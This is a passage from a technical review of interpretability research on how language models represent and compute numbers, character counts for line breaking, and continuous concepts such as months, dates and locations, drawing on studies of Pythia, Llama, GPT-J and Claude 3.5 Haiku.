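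Nikankin and colleagues tested these labels with two ablations. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. In the second, they identified the rules each prompt satisfied and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

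A simple collection of rules explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that prompts the model answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average, not fewer as they had expected, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. So the graded size of the activations matters, as it would in analog computation, and a list of which rules apply would leave it out.

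### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Its attribution graph uses features from a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. The transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to imitate the MLP layers' outputs, and each of its features can write to several layers.

They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid of all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends on the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, because pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. A feature that is active when the sum is near 92, for example, appears as a wide stripe. A feature that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as a lattice of dots.

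The graph contains one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum of about 92. On the second, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The diagram in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a third path of intermediate precision. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

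Experiments in the companion paper confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the paths are separate than that each feature is labeled correctly.

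The middle step of each path uses what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The companion paper explains why the model needs them. If a neuron's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number being added, then its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A neuron that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so detecting a sum of exactly 5 takes an intermediate step.

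This argument doesn't apply directly to Llama, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. Such a neuron could compute ReLU(a + b − 4.5) × (5.5 − (a + b)), which is positive only when a + b is 5.

The model also uses the same features outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

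### How a wave becomes a lookup table

Waves and lookup tables sound like different mechanisms, but a neuron can turn one into the other by changing its threshold. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives waves with period 10 from both numbers, so that its activation is

ReLU(cos(36°(a − 6)) + cos(36°(b − 9)) − t)

The two cosines add up to 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. If only one of the digits is off by one, they add up to 1.81. With a threshold t of 1.9, the neuron is active only for 6 and 9, which makes it one entry in an addition table. With a threshold of 0, it is active for 41 of the 100 pairs of last digits, much like the broadly tuned neurons in modular addition networks. The width of the tuning curve measures this difference.

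Several of the experiments, including the classification by rules, would come out the same way in both cases. If a neuron's activation is the pure wave cos(36°(a + b − 5)), the tenth of prompts on which it is most active are exactly the ones whose sum ends in 5, so it would match the rule "the result ends in 5" perfectly. Removing all the neurons whose waves peak at sums ending in 5 would hurt those sums most, as would removing lookups for them. Counting neurons doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since between 1% and 2% of neurons are enough in both.

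Replacing activations is more informative than removing them, because the replacement has to get the graded values right. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the values predicted by waves, and the model kept 75% of its accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations did not include the equivalent test, which would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts. Running both tests on the same neurons would compare the two accounts directly. A rule such as "between 150 and 180" predicts a flat response with sharp edges, while a wave predicts a gradual rise and fall.

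If neurons raised the scores of all numbers ending in 5 equally, and of no others, they would produce a wave with period 3.3 as strong as the one with period 10. Zhou and colleagues did not find period 3.3 among the strongest short waves in GPT-2-XL. This is evidence against a pure last-digit lookup in that model, but it is consistent with a combination of smoother waves and separate rules for remainders after division by 2 and 5.

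The companion paper, however, reports features in Claude for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95 followed by any digit. The helix's waves can't describe these features. But a transcoder is trained to keep few features active, so it may divide a smooth response into narrow pieces. The paper acknowledges that its features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

For last digits, the two accounts most likely describe one mechanism, in which neurons with different thresholds receive the numbers as points on circles and respond to more or less narrow regions of those circles. The evidence that the inputs are smooth is fairly strong, because the helix can replace the real activations. It is still unknown how narrow the neurons' responses are, and whether the total depends on their errors cancelling, as in quadrature. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*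 (2026) likewise describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Later models and other ways of writing numbers

The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds using circles is stronger now than it was in 2025. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that the helix for a + b fitted this model less well than the other two, and suspected that its multiplying neurons had resulted in a different method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition module in layer 18 of the same model. The module adds on several circles in parallel, and its neurons fall into groups according to the circle they read from and write to.

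Llama also uses the module for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. Goodfire could change the month by moving the module's output around its circles, but only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. This shows that the later layers can use the circles, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on them at their natural size.

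Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extended the heuristics account to word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, they identified the important neurons separately for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the shared neurons mostly matched the same types of rule in every format. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures.

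The result suggests that the formats share machinery, but it isn't evidence that the model uses rules rather than waves. Naganna and colleagues took these neurons from the layers in which a probe can already read the answer, so the copied activations may carry an answer the model has already computed, by whatever method.

The findings about GPT-J's errors don't extend to models that write numbers one digit at a time. Such a model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must compute the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the open model Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. The paper defines a column's carry potential as the total of the column sums to its right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the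 potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

In the model's last layer, the activations for a given column total varied smoothly with this potential, and wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between neighbouring digits. Wen and colleagues propose that the model treats the carry as a continuous quantity, estimating the potential with some noise and then rounding it. If the true value is 0.99, an error of 0.02 is enough to add a false carry and make the digit 1 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark had ruled out carrying as the source of GPT-J's errors, so how a model splits numbers into tokens seems to affect both how it adds them and what errors it makes.

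## Position inside a language model: counting characters to break a line

Language models can add numbers given in the prompt, but they can also track quantities that the text never states. Old emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Its input is a list of tokens, which doesn't specify how many characters each token contains or where the right-hand margin is.

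*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide when to break a line. The study first appeared on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2025. In its main example, each line of text has at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku predicts it.

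To break a line in the right place, the model has to count the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the word it would write next.

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed all the newlines and rewrapped the text to maximum widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability, whatever the width. Because the text was synthetic, the researchers knew the exact character count at every token. They looked for related features in a dictionary of 10 million, trained with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

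### A curve that a linear probe mistakes for a line

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average activation of features in the early layers against the character count and found ten with smooth tuning curves. Each feature is active over a range of counts, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Because the ranges overlap, two features are usually active at once. At the word "called", for example, one feature covering roughly 35 to 55 characters was active, along with another covering roughly 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors and place cells.

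A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (layer numbers start at 0) predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model uses more than one direction to represent the count. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to hold 95% of the variation among them, whereas one dimension would hold nearly all of it if they lay on a straight line.

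The probe still succeeds because it only needs one direction along which the count rises steadily. A helix with coordinates (cos wt, sin wt, t) has such a direction, since its third coordinate is t itself. But a probe that reads only that coordinate misses the other two.

The ten features capture most of this curve. Average activations reconstructed from these features alone stayed close to the real averages, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The count is approximate. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, had a typical error of about 5 characters after layer 1.

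Two interventions tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing its main dimensions from one early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. The second intervention changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. For a chosen count c, the researchers replaced the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations for counts of 42 and c. They did this in three neighbouring layers, with a matching change at the previous token. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This is better evidence than the ablation, because the prediction follows a particular false count.

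### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and it corresponds to ripples in the curve.

They attribute the ripples to a shortage of dimensions. To distinguish counts well, the model needs each count's vector to be similar only to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions has ripples.

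The calculation is easiest if the counts lie around a circle. The ideal similarity between two vectors is then a narrow peak around θ = 0, where θ is the angle between their positions on the circle. Such a peak is a sum of waves, and the best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant term and the two slowest waves. If the peak is very narrow, these terms have almost equal strength, and the similarity becomes

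(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to zero at 72°. It reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 at 180°, on the opposite side of the circle.

Gurnee and colleagues also simulated a physical model of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve with the same ringing. The curve bends more when the zone of attraction is narrower or there are more dimensions.

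The simulation shows that ripples arise without being designed whenever many values have to stay distinguishable in a small space. But the claim that Haiku's curve is optimal assumes that each count should resemble only its neighbours, and neither model shows that training favours this. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that a linear map generally can't slide the simulated curves along themselves, as Haiku's attention heads need to do with its curve. The circle calculation allows this because each step is a rotation of Fourier features, as with grid cells. Haiku's curve is close to this form, with Fourier components explaining at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

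### Adding up token lengths

In Haiku, the outputs of attention heads affect the character count about four times as much as the outputs of MLP layers do, so the graded contributions that add up to the count come mainly from attention heads rather than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore left the MLP layers out of this part of the analysis.

An attention head computes a vector from each earlier token and outputs a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that add up to 1. A head can use this average to count tokens. At the start of a line, it puts all its weight on the last newline, and as the line gets longer, it moves weight onto the words. The weight left on the newline indicates how many tokens have gone by. One head soon has no weight left to move, so Haiku uses several heads that start moving weight at different points in the line.

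Suppose an attention head starts spreading its weight over the last r tokens after the first s tokens of a line. It can then produce two basic estimates of the character count. Tokens average a little over four characters, so the estimate is about 4s characters when all the weight is on the newline and about 4(s + r) when none is. For s = 4 and r = 6, the estimates are about 16 and 40 characters.

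L0H1, a head in the first layer, roughly fits this description. It attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. At first its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40. The head then corrects for the actual lengths of the tokens, which their embeddings encode. Tokens of fewer than four characters lower the estimate towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more raise it. When only part of its attention is on the newline, the output blends the two estimates.

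As a single head of this kind shifts its weight from the newline to the words, its output moves along a nearly straight line between two vectors, so one head can't produce a curve. Several heads whose outputs move at different points and in different directions add up to a curve, much as ramps with different thresholds add up to a parabola. Heads in the second layer receive this curve as input, so their own outputs are curved, and they sharpen the estimate. Five heads in the first layer together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

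### Measuring the distance to the margin

Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, using a separate family of features that represent the number of characters since the previous newline. At each word, the model has to compare this width with the current character count.

Attention heads can compare the count with the width because the weight a head gives to an earlier token depends on the inner product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that the inner product is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

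A single circle is enough to show why this works. Let the count i lie at the angle wi and the width k at the angle wk. If the head rotates the count by a further wε, the inner product is

cos(w(k − i − ε))

This depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and is largest when ε characters remain. If the model stored the character count and the line width as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 40 on a 50-character line and a count of 20 on a 100-character line would both give 2,000, even though 10 characters remain on the first line and 80 on the second.

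The head's weights fit this account. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count i and width k are most similar when i equals k, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. After the boundary head's weight matrices transform them, their similarity peaks near 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One boundary head can't measure the distance alone because its response rises and then falls. Of the three heads the researchers examined, head 0 gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. As before,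 removing these two dimensions mainly affected newlines, and replacing their values with the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction.

### Whether the next word fits

Late in the network, the activations also contain the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of remaining characters from 1 to 15, and for each next-token length from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages varied along nearly perpendicular directions. Their sum therefore acts like a point with two coordinates, one for the space left and one for the length of the next word. A flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a weighted sum is enough to determine whether the next word fits.

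The researchers derived such a boundary from the averages, and it had an AUC of 0.91 on real text. This means that 91% of the time, a random position where a newline belonged scored higher than a random position where it didn't. Some of the errors occurred because the analysis took a shortcut and used the length of the actual next token instead of the one Haiku predicted. Gurnee and colleagues also think the flat boundary is only part of the mechanism, because it doesn't explain how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

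In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature activates when the next word would run past the margin. Its two main inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching margin. The computation therefore ends in a single feature with a clear meaning, even though the count behind it is spread over many heads.

### Character pairs that disrupt the count

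If counting depends on attention to the last newline, text that draws attention elsewhere should disrupt the counting. Gurnee and colleagues searched a wider range of text for places where the counting heads behaved differently. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code and use "@@" as a separator, they found that heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead.

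The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads gave some of their attention to "@@", and Haiku's newline prediction broke down. The researchers also tried 180 character pairs. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly from code or used as separators, lowered the probability much more, and many of these also drew attention away from the newlines.

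The "@@" result is a good test of the account because the researchers used the mechanism to find a failure that the task alone would not suggest. The correlation across the other pairs is weaker evidence, because code symbols in the middle of prose could also make a newline less likely by changing what kind of text Haiku predicts.

### The same computation in open models

Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the counting curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families on 1,000 web documents with 150-character lines:

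| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

All the models except GPT-2 had smooth curves, with 94% to 98% of the variance in three dimensions. The probes worked best in later layers than they did in Haiku. The largest version of GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size.

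All the lines had the same width, so these results don't establish whether the probes detected the character count or the number of characters remaining. The two always added up to 150, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The stronger models' curves made one turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the full range of the data, and a single turn isn't evidence that the code is periodic.

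Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested a wider range of lines in Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the relevant directions for character counts up to 150, but only 18% for counts up to 300, because the curve didn't make a second turn. Llama uses something in the count curve's three main dimensions, since removing them raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

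Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to Llama's weights that moved its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on its predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the predictions. However, the helix seems to explain little of this improvement. Copying the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one only reduced the error to 12.9. Training the model to represent the count along a single straight direction reduced it to 7.9, almost as good as the helix. In Haiku, by contrast, changing six dimensions was enough to alter the prediction.

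Language models also seem to compare two curves in tasks other than line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded at different distances from the end. In a second task, with several random strings of the same length, the heads compared curves for the current position and the target length. The two curves mostly lined up where position and length matched, and their similarities showed ringing.

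A probe that Dunefsky and colleagues built from these heads' outputs was also active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells. They selected these examples by hand and did not test whether the heads affect the predictions in each case. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it extends the finding to another model and other tasks.

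The MLP neurons that the Haiku study left out can also represent the count. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to widths from 30 to 80 and ran them through Gemma 3 4B. The activations formed a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22. Of the eight transcoder features at layer 20 with the clearest peaks at particular positions, seven each followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. These neurons therefore resemble the curve detectors in image networks.

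It is less clear how much these neurons matter for line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that removing them only slightly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting newlines, and that the count subspace had a stronger effect in the first few layers, before the spiral appears.

### Features, geometry and the "complexity tax"

Gurnee and colleagues argue that dictionary features and geometry describe the same object. A position in the line corresponds to a pattern of activity in ten features, or equally to a point on a curve. The evidence is good for the representation, since the ten features reproduce the curve closely.

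The features may also divide the curve less arbitrarily than expected, since dictionaries of three different sizes contained features with very similar tuning curves. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point from which to develop. The Gemma results raise another possibility, that the features' positions on the curve follow those of the network's existing neurons, although a transcoder is likely to find the neurons of the MLP layer it imitates. Still, the division isn't completely fixed in Haiku, where three features covered roughly the same range of counts but responded differently to the line width.

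The geometric description explains the computation more simply than the description in terms of features. With features, a boundary head needs a separate weight for every pair of a count feature and a width feature, so ten of each would require 100 weights. The geometric description needs only a curve for each quantity and a rotation. A list of the 100 weights would be accurate, but it wouldn't make it obvious that the result depends only on the difference between width and count. Gurnee and colleagues call this needless complexity a "complexity tax". Bhalla and colleagues similarly conclude that only the whole group of features along a curve has geometric meaning.

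The geometric description also led to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, the researchers inferred that there had to be others, because one head couldn't produce a curved output. They would not have inferred this from a list of the first head's feature weights.

But they needed the features to find the geometry. They first tried using only probes and activation swaps, and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent separately, and they didn't expect it to store the line width only at newlines. The features were also confusing at first. Dozens seemed related to newlines, and the differences between them became clear only on synthetic text with known counts. T-Tech also found that automatically generated labels often missed the role of position features in open models.

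To find the curve, someone therefore had to suspect that the character count mattered, label every token with its count and average the activations at each value. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of researchers' time and is much harder for concepts without an obvious scale. They also left open how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles uncertainty in its count. They relied entirely on dictionary features to study the steps that lead Haiku to the word "aluminum".

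## Time, place and other continuous concepts in language models

Haiku has to work out the character count, but many continuous quantities are associated with particular words. Lisbon has a latitude, *Hamlet* has a date, and Tuesday has a position in the week. Language models learn such facts from text, and their activations often arrange the words along a line, a circle or a curve. But a model can have such a shape in its activations without using it in any computation. To show that the model uses the shape, an experimenter has to move the activations along it and check that the output changes to match the new value.

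### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models represent where places are and when events happened. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places around the world through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines.

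On names they weren't trained on, the probes for the largest model had an R² of 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York. For dates, R² ranged from 0.746 to 0.885. Probes with a layer of 256 neurons did hardly any better, so a weighted sum can recover most of the information that such a probe can find.

The probes could succeed even if the model had no map. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe could weight each direction by the latitude of the country's centre, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location, so chance is 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the error from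 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. The model therefore seems to have more than country labels, although, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, it could have labels for larger and smaller regions. The increase was smaller for time, where leaving out a century raised the error for death years only from 0.115 to 0.119.

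They also found single neurons that tracked location or date fairly well. In Llama 2 7B, they set one such neuron to different activations while the model predicted when a famous song, film and book had been written, and the predicted decade changed each time. This is some evidence that the model uses the timeline, but it comes from one neuron and three sentences. The probing results for the map don't show that the model uses it, because a probe only reads activations.

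### Circles, curves and a bowl

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They grouped SAE dictionary features with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century did the same in other groups' plots. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

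A feature is called irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. This definition is meant to exclude shapes that are only two ordinary features plotted together. Points on a circle meet the definition because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

Bhalla and colleagues started from known concepts instead. They wrote template sentences in which only one value changed, such as an age or a temperature, and plotted the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B along their main directions of variation. Ages and temperatures lay along smooth curves. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with one dimension for hue, which runs in a circle, and another for lightness.

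### How word statistics produce a circle

Older methods such as word2vec give each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends only on which words appear near each other in text. These embeddings don't answer questions or do addition, but in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the circle of months in them too and proved why it appears.

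Their explanation relies on a symmetry. The gap between two months almost entirely determines how much more often than chance they appear together, so March and April are related in much the same way as August and September.

A made-up example shows what follows. Let the association between two months be 3 minus the gap, so that it is 3 for a month with itself, 2 for neighbours and −3 for months half a year apart. Embedding methods look for vectors whose inner products reproduce this table of associations. Now take a wave with a period of one year, cos(30°j) for month j, and add up its twelve values, each weighted by that month's association with month m. Because the weights depend only on the gap, the result is a sum of shifted copies of the same wave, which is again a wave with the same period:

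Σ association(m, j) cos(30°j) = 14.9 cos(30°m)

The sine does the same. These waves are therefore the table's principal components, and 14.9 measures how much of the table each one accounts for. The corresponding number is 2.0 for waves with a period of 4 months, 1.1 for a period of 2.4 months, and zero for all the others. This gives month m the vector

(1.58 cos 30°m, 1.58 sin 30°m, 0.58 cos 90°m, 0.58 sin 90°m, 0.42 cos 150°m, 0.42 sin 150°m)

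For neighbouring months, the inner product is 2.49 cos 30° + 0.33 cos 90° + 0.18 cos 150°, which is 2, as required. The first two coordinates contain 83% of the squared length, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. The other four coordinates add ripples to that circle.

Years don't wrap around, so the curve that Karkada and colleagues derived for them is open, but it is also built from sines and cosines. For the American states, the main directions are slow waves across the map. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves makes the approximation more accurate. A probe that finds longitude could therefore be combining waves that don't individually represent longitude.

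When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from a table of word co-occurrences based on Wikipedia, the embeddings still put the months in order around a circle. Many other words are seasonal, and they are enough to recover the order. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August".

The proofs cover word embeddings, though the predicted shapes also matched the activations of large language models. They don't directly explain Haiku's curve for the character count, because the count isn't a word and has no neighbours in the text. But they show that a circle of months can form in a system that never calculates a date, so finding such a circle in a language model is no evidence that the model calculates with it.

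### What distance along a curve means

On a curve, two values are separated by both a straight-line distance and a distance along the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when the distance along the curve matches the difference in meaning. They assume that each value z of a concept has its own unit vector v(z), which changes continuously with z, and that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on their difference d. If the similarity is g(d²), with g(0) = 1, then for small d

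‖v(z) − v(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Every small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the whole curve. However much a curve for years bends, the path from 1900 to 1950 would be as long as the path from 1949 to 1999, though the straight-line distances could be quite different.

In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order. This is stronger evidence that the curve keeps the years in order than it is for the claim about lengths. Modell and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses the curve.

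In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared distances between Llama 3.1 8B's activations with distances between its output probabilities. One task asked questions such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the average outputs. For ages, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve, compared with only 0.36 for straight-line distances in activation space. The high correlation is partly automatic, because if neighbouring ages are about equally far apart on each curve, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of years between two ages.

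A curve may also be useful to the model. If ages lay on a straight line, a weighted sum of the activations could only rise or fall steadily with age. Modell and colleagues point out that a curve with coordinates z, z² and z³ lets a weighted sum produce any cubic polynomial, so the next layer can respond most strongly to a middle value such as 40. The Haiku researchers instead attributed the bends to a shortage of dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' derivation, the ripples appear even when there are as many dimensions as the statistics require. The three explanations could all be true, and none of these studies distinguishes between them.

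### Whether a model adds days on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about days of the week, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles but correctly answered only 10 and 8, about what guessing would give.

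For the two larger models, they fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day or month. They then moved the activation to the circle's point for a different day or month and set the rest of the activation vector at that token and layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a real prompt. When they tried points across the plane of Mistral's weekday circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

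This passes the test for the input, since the model gets its starting day from a position on the circle. It doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating that position two sevenths of a turn, because later layers could equally well treat the seven points as seven separate labels.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds a number of days to a weekday. They trained a method to find the parts of the activations that carry the starting day, the number of days to add and the answer. The two inputs combine in the MLP at layer 18, where the addition module that Llama also uses for plain numbers produces an ordinary sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The answer doesn't appear on a weekday circle until layers 22 to 25.

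Copying activations between prompts confirmed this. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September, but they produced different numbers when copied, so the model hadn't yet reduced them to a month. For 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum, which means the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month.

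The addition depends on a small population of neurons. Setting 28 neurons to zero, about 0.2% of the layer, lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others to zero lowered it only to 86%. For "four hours after 18:00", the output vectors of the neurons for one circle, scaled by their activations, add up to an arrow that points to 22 on that circle. This is the same kind of sum as the population vector in motor cortex, but with only a few neurons per circle. Some circles have so few that each neuron has a clear role. The circle with period 2 has two, and removing them shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

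The base-10 circles therefore pass the test in Feucht and colleagues' experiments, which also give evidence against the idea that Llama adds on the weekday circle. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, whose interventions changed the input to the calculation. Nobody has shown that Mistral works in the same way.

### Between Wednesday and Thursday

If the weekday circle represents a continuous quantity, points between two days should also be meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" and found that the output probabilities changed smoothly. They report the same result for other concepts, using tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code or describing a temperature in words.

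These results pass the test, because moving the activations changes the output in the expected direction. But the smoothness of that change is weak evidence that the model represents a continuous quantity. A network's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations, so they would also change smoothly if we gradually moved the activations from those for "cat" to those for "dog".

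Wurgaft and colleagues compared two routes between days that are further apart. Along the fitted curve, probability passed through the days in calendar order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of such lines, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single value of the concept. This shows that straight-line steering can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about what the arcs between days mean. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the model should name those days on the way regardless of what the arcs mean.

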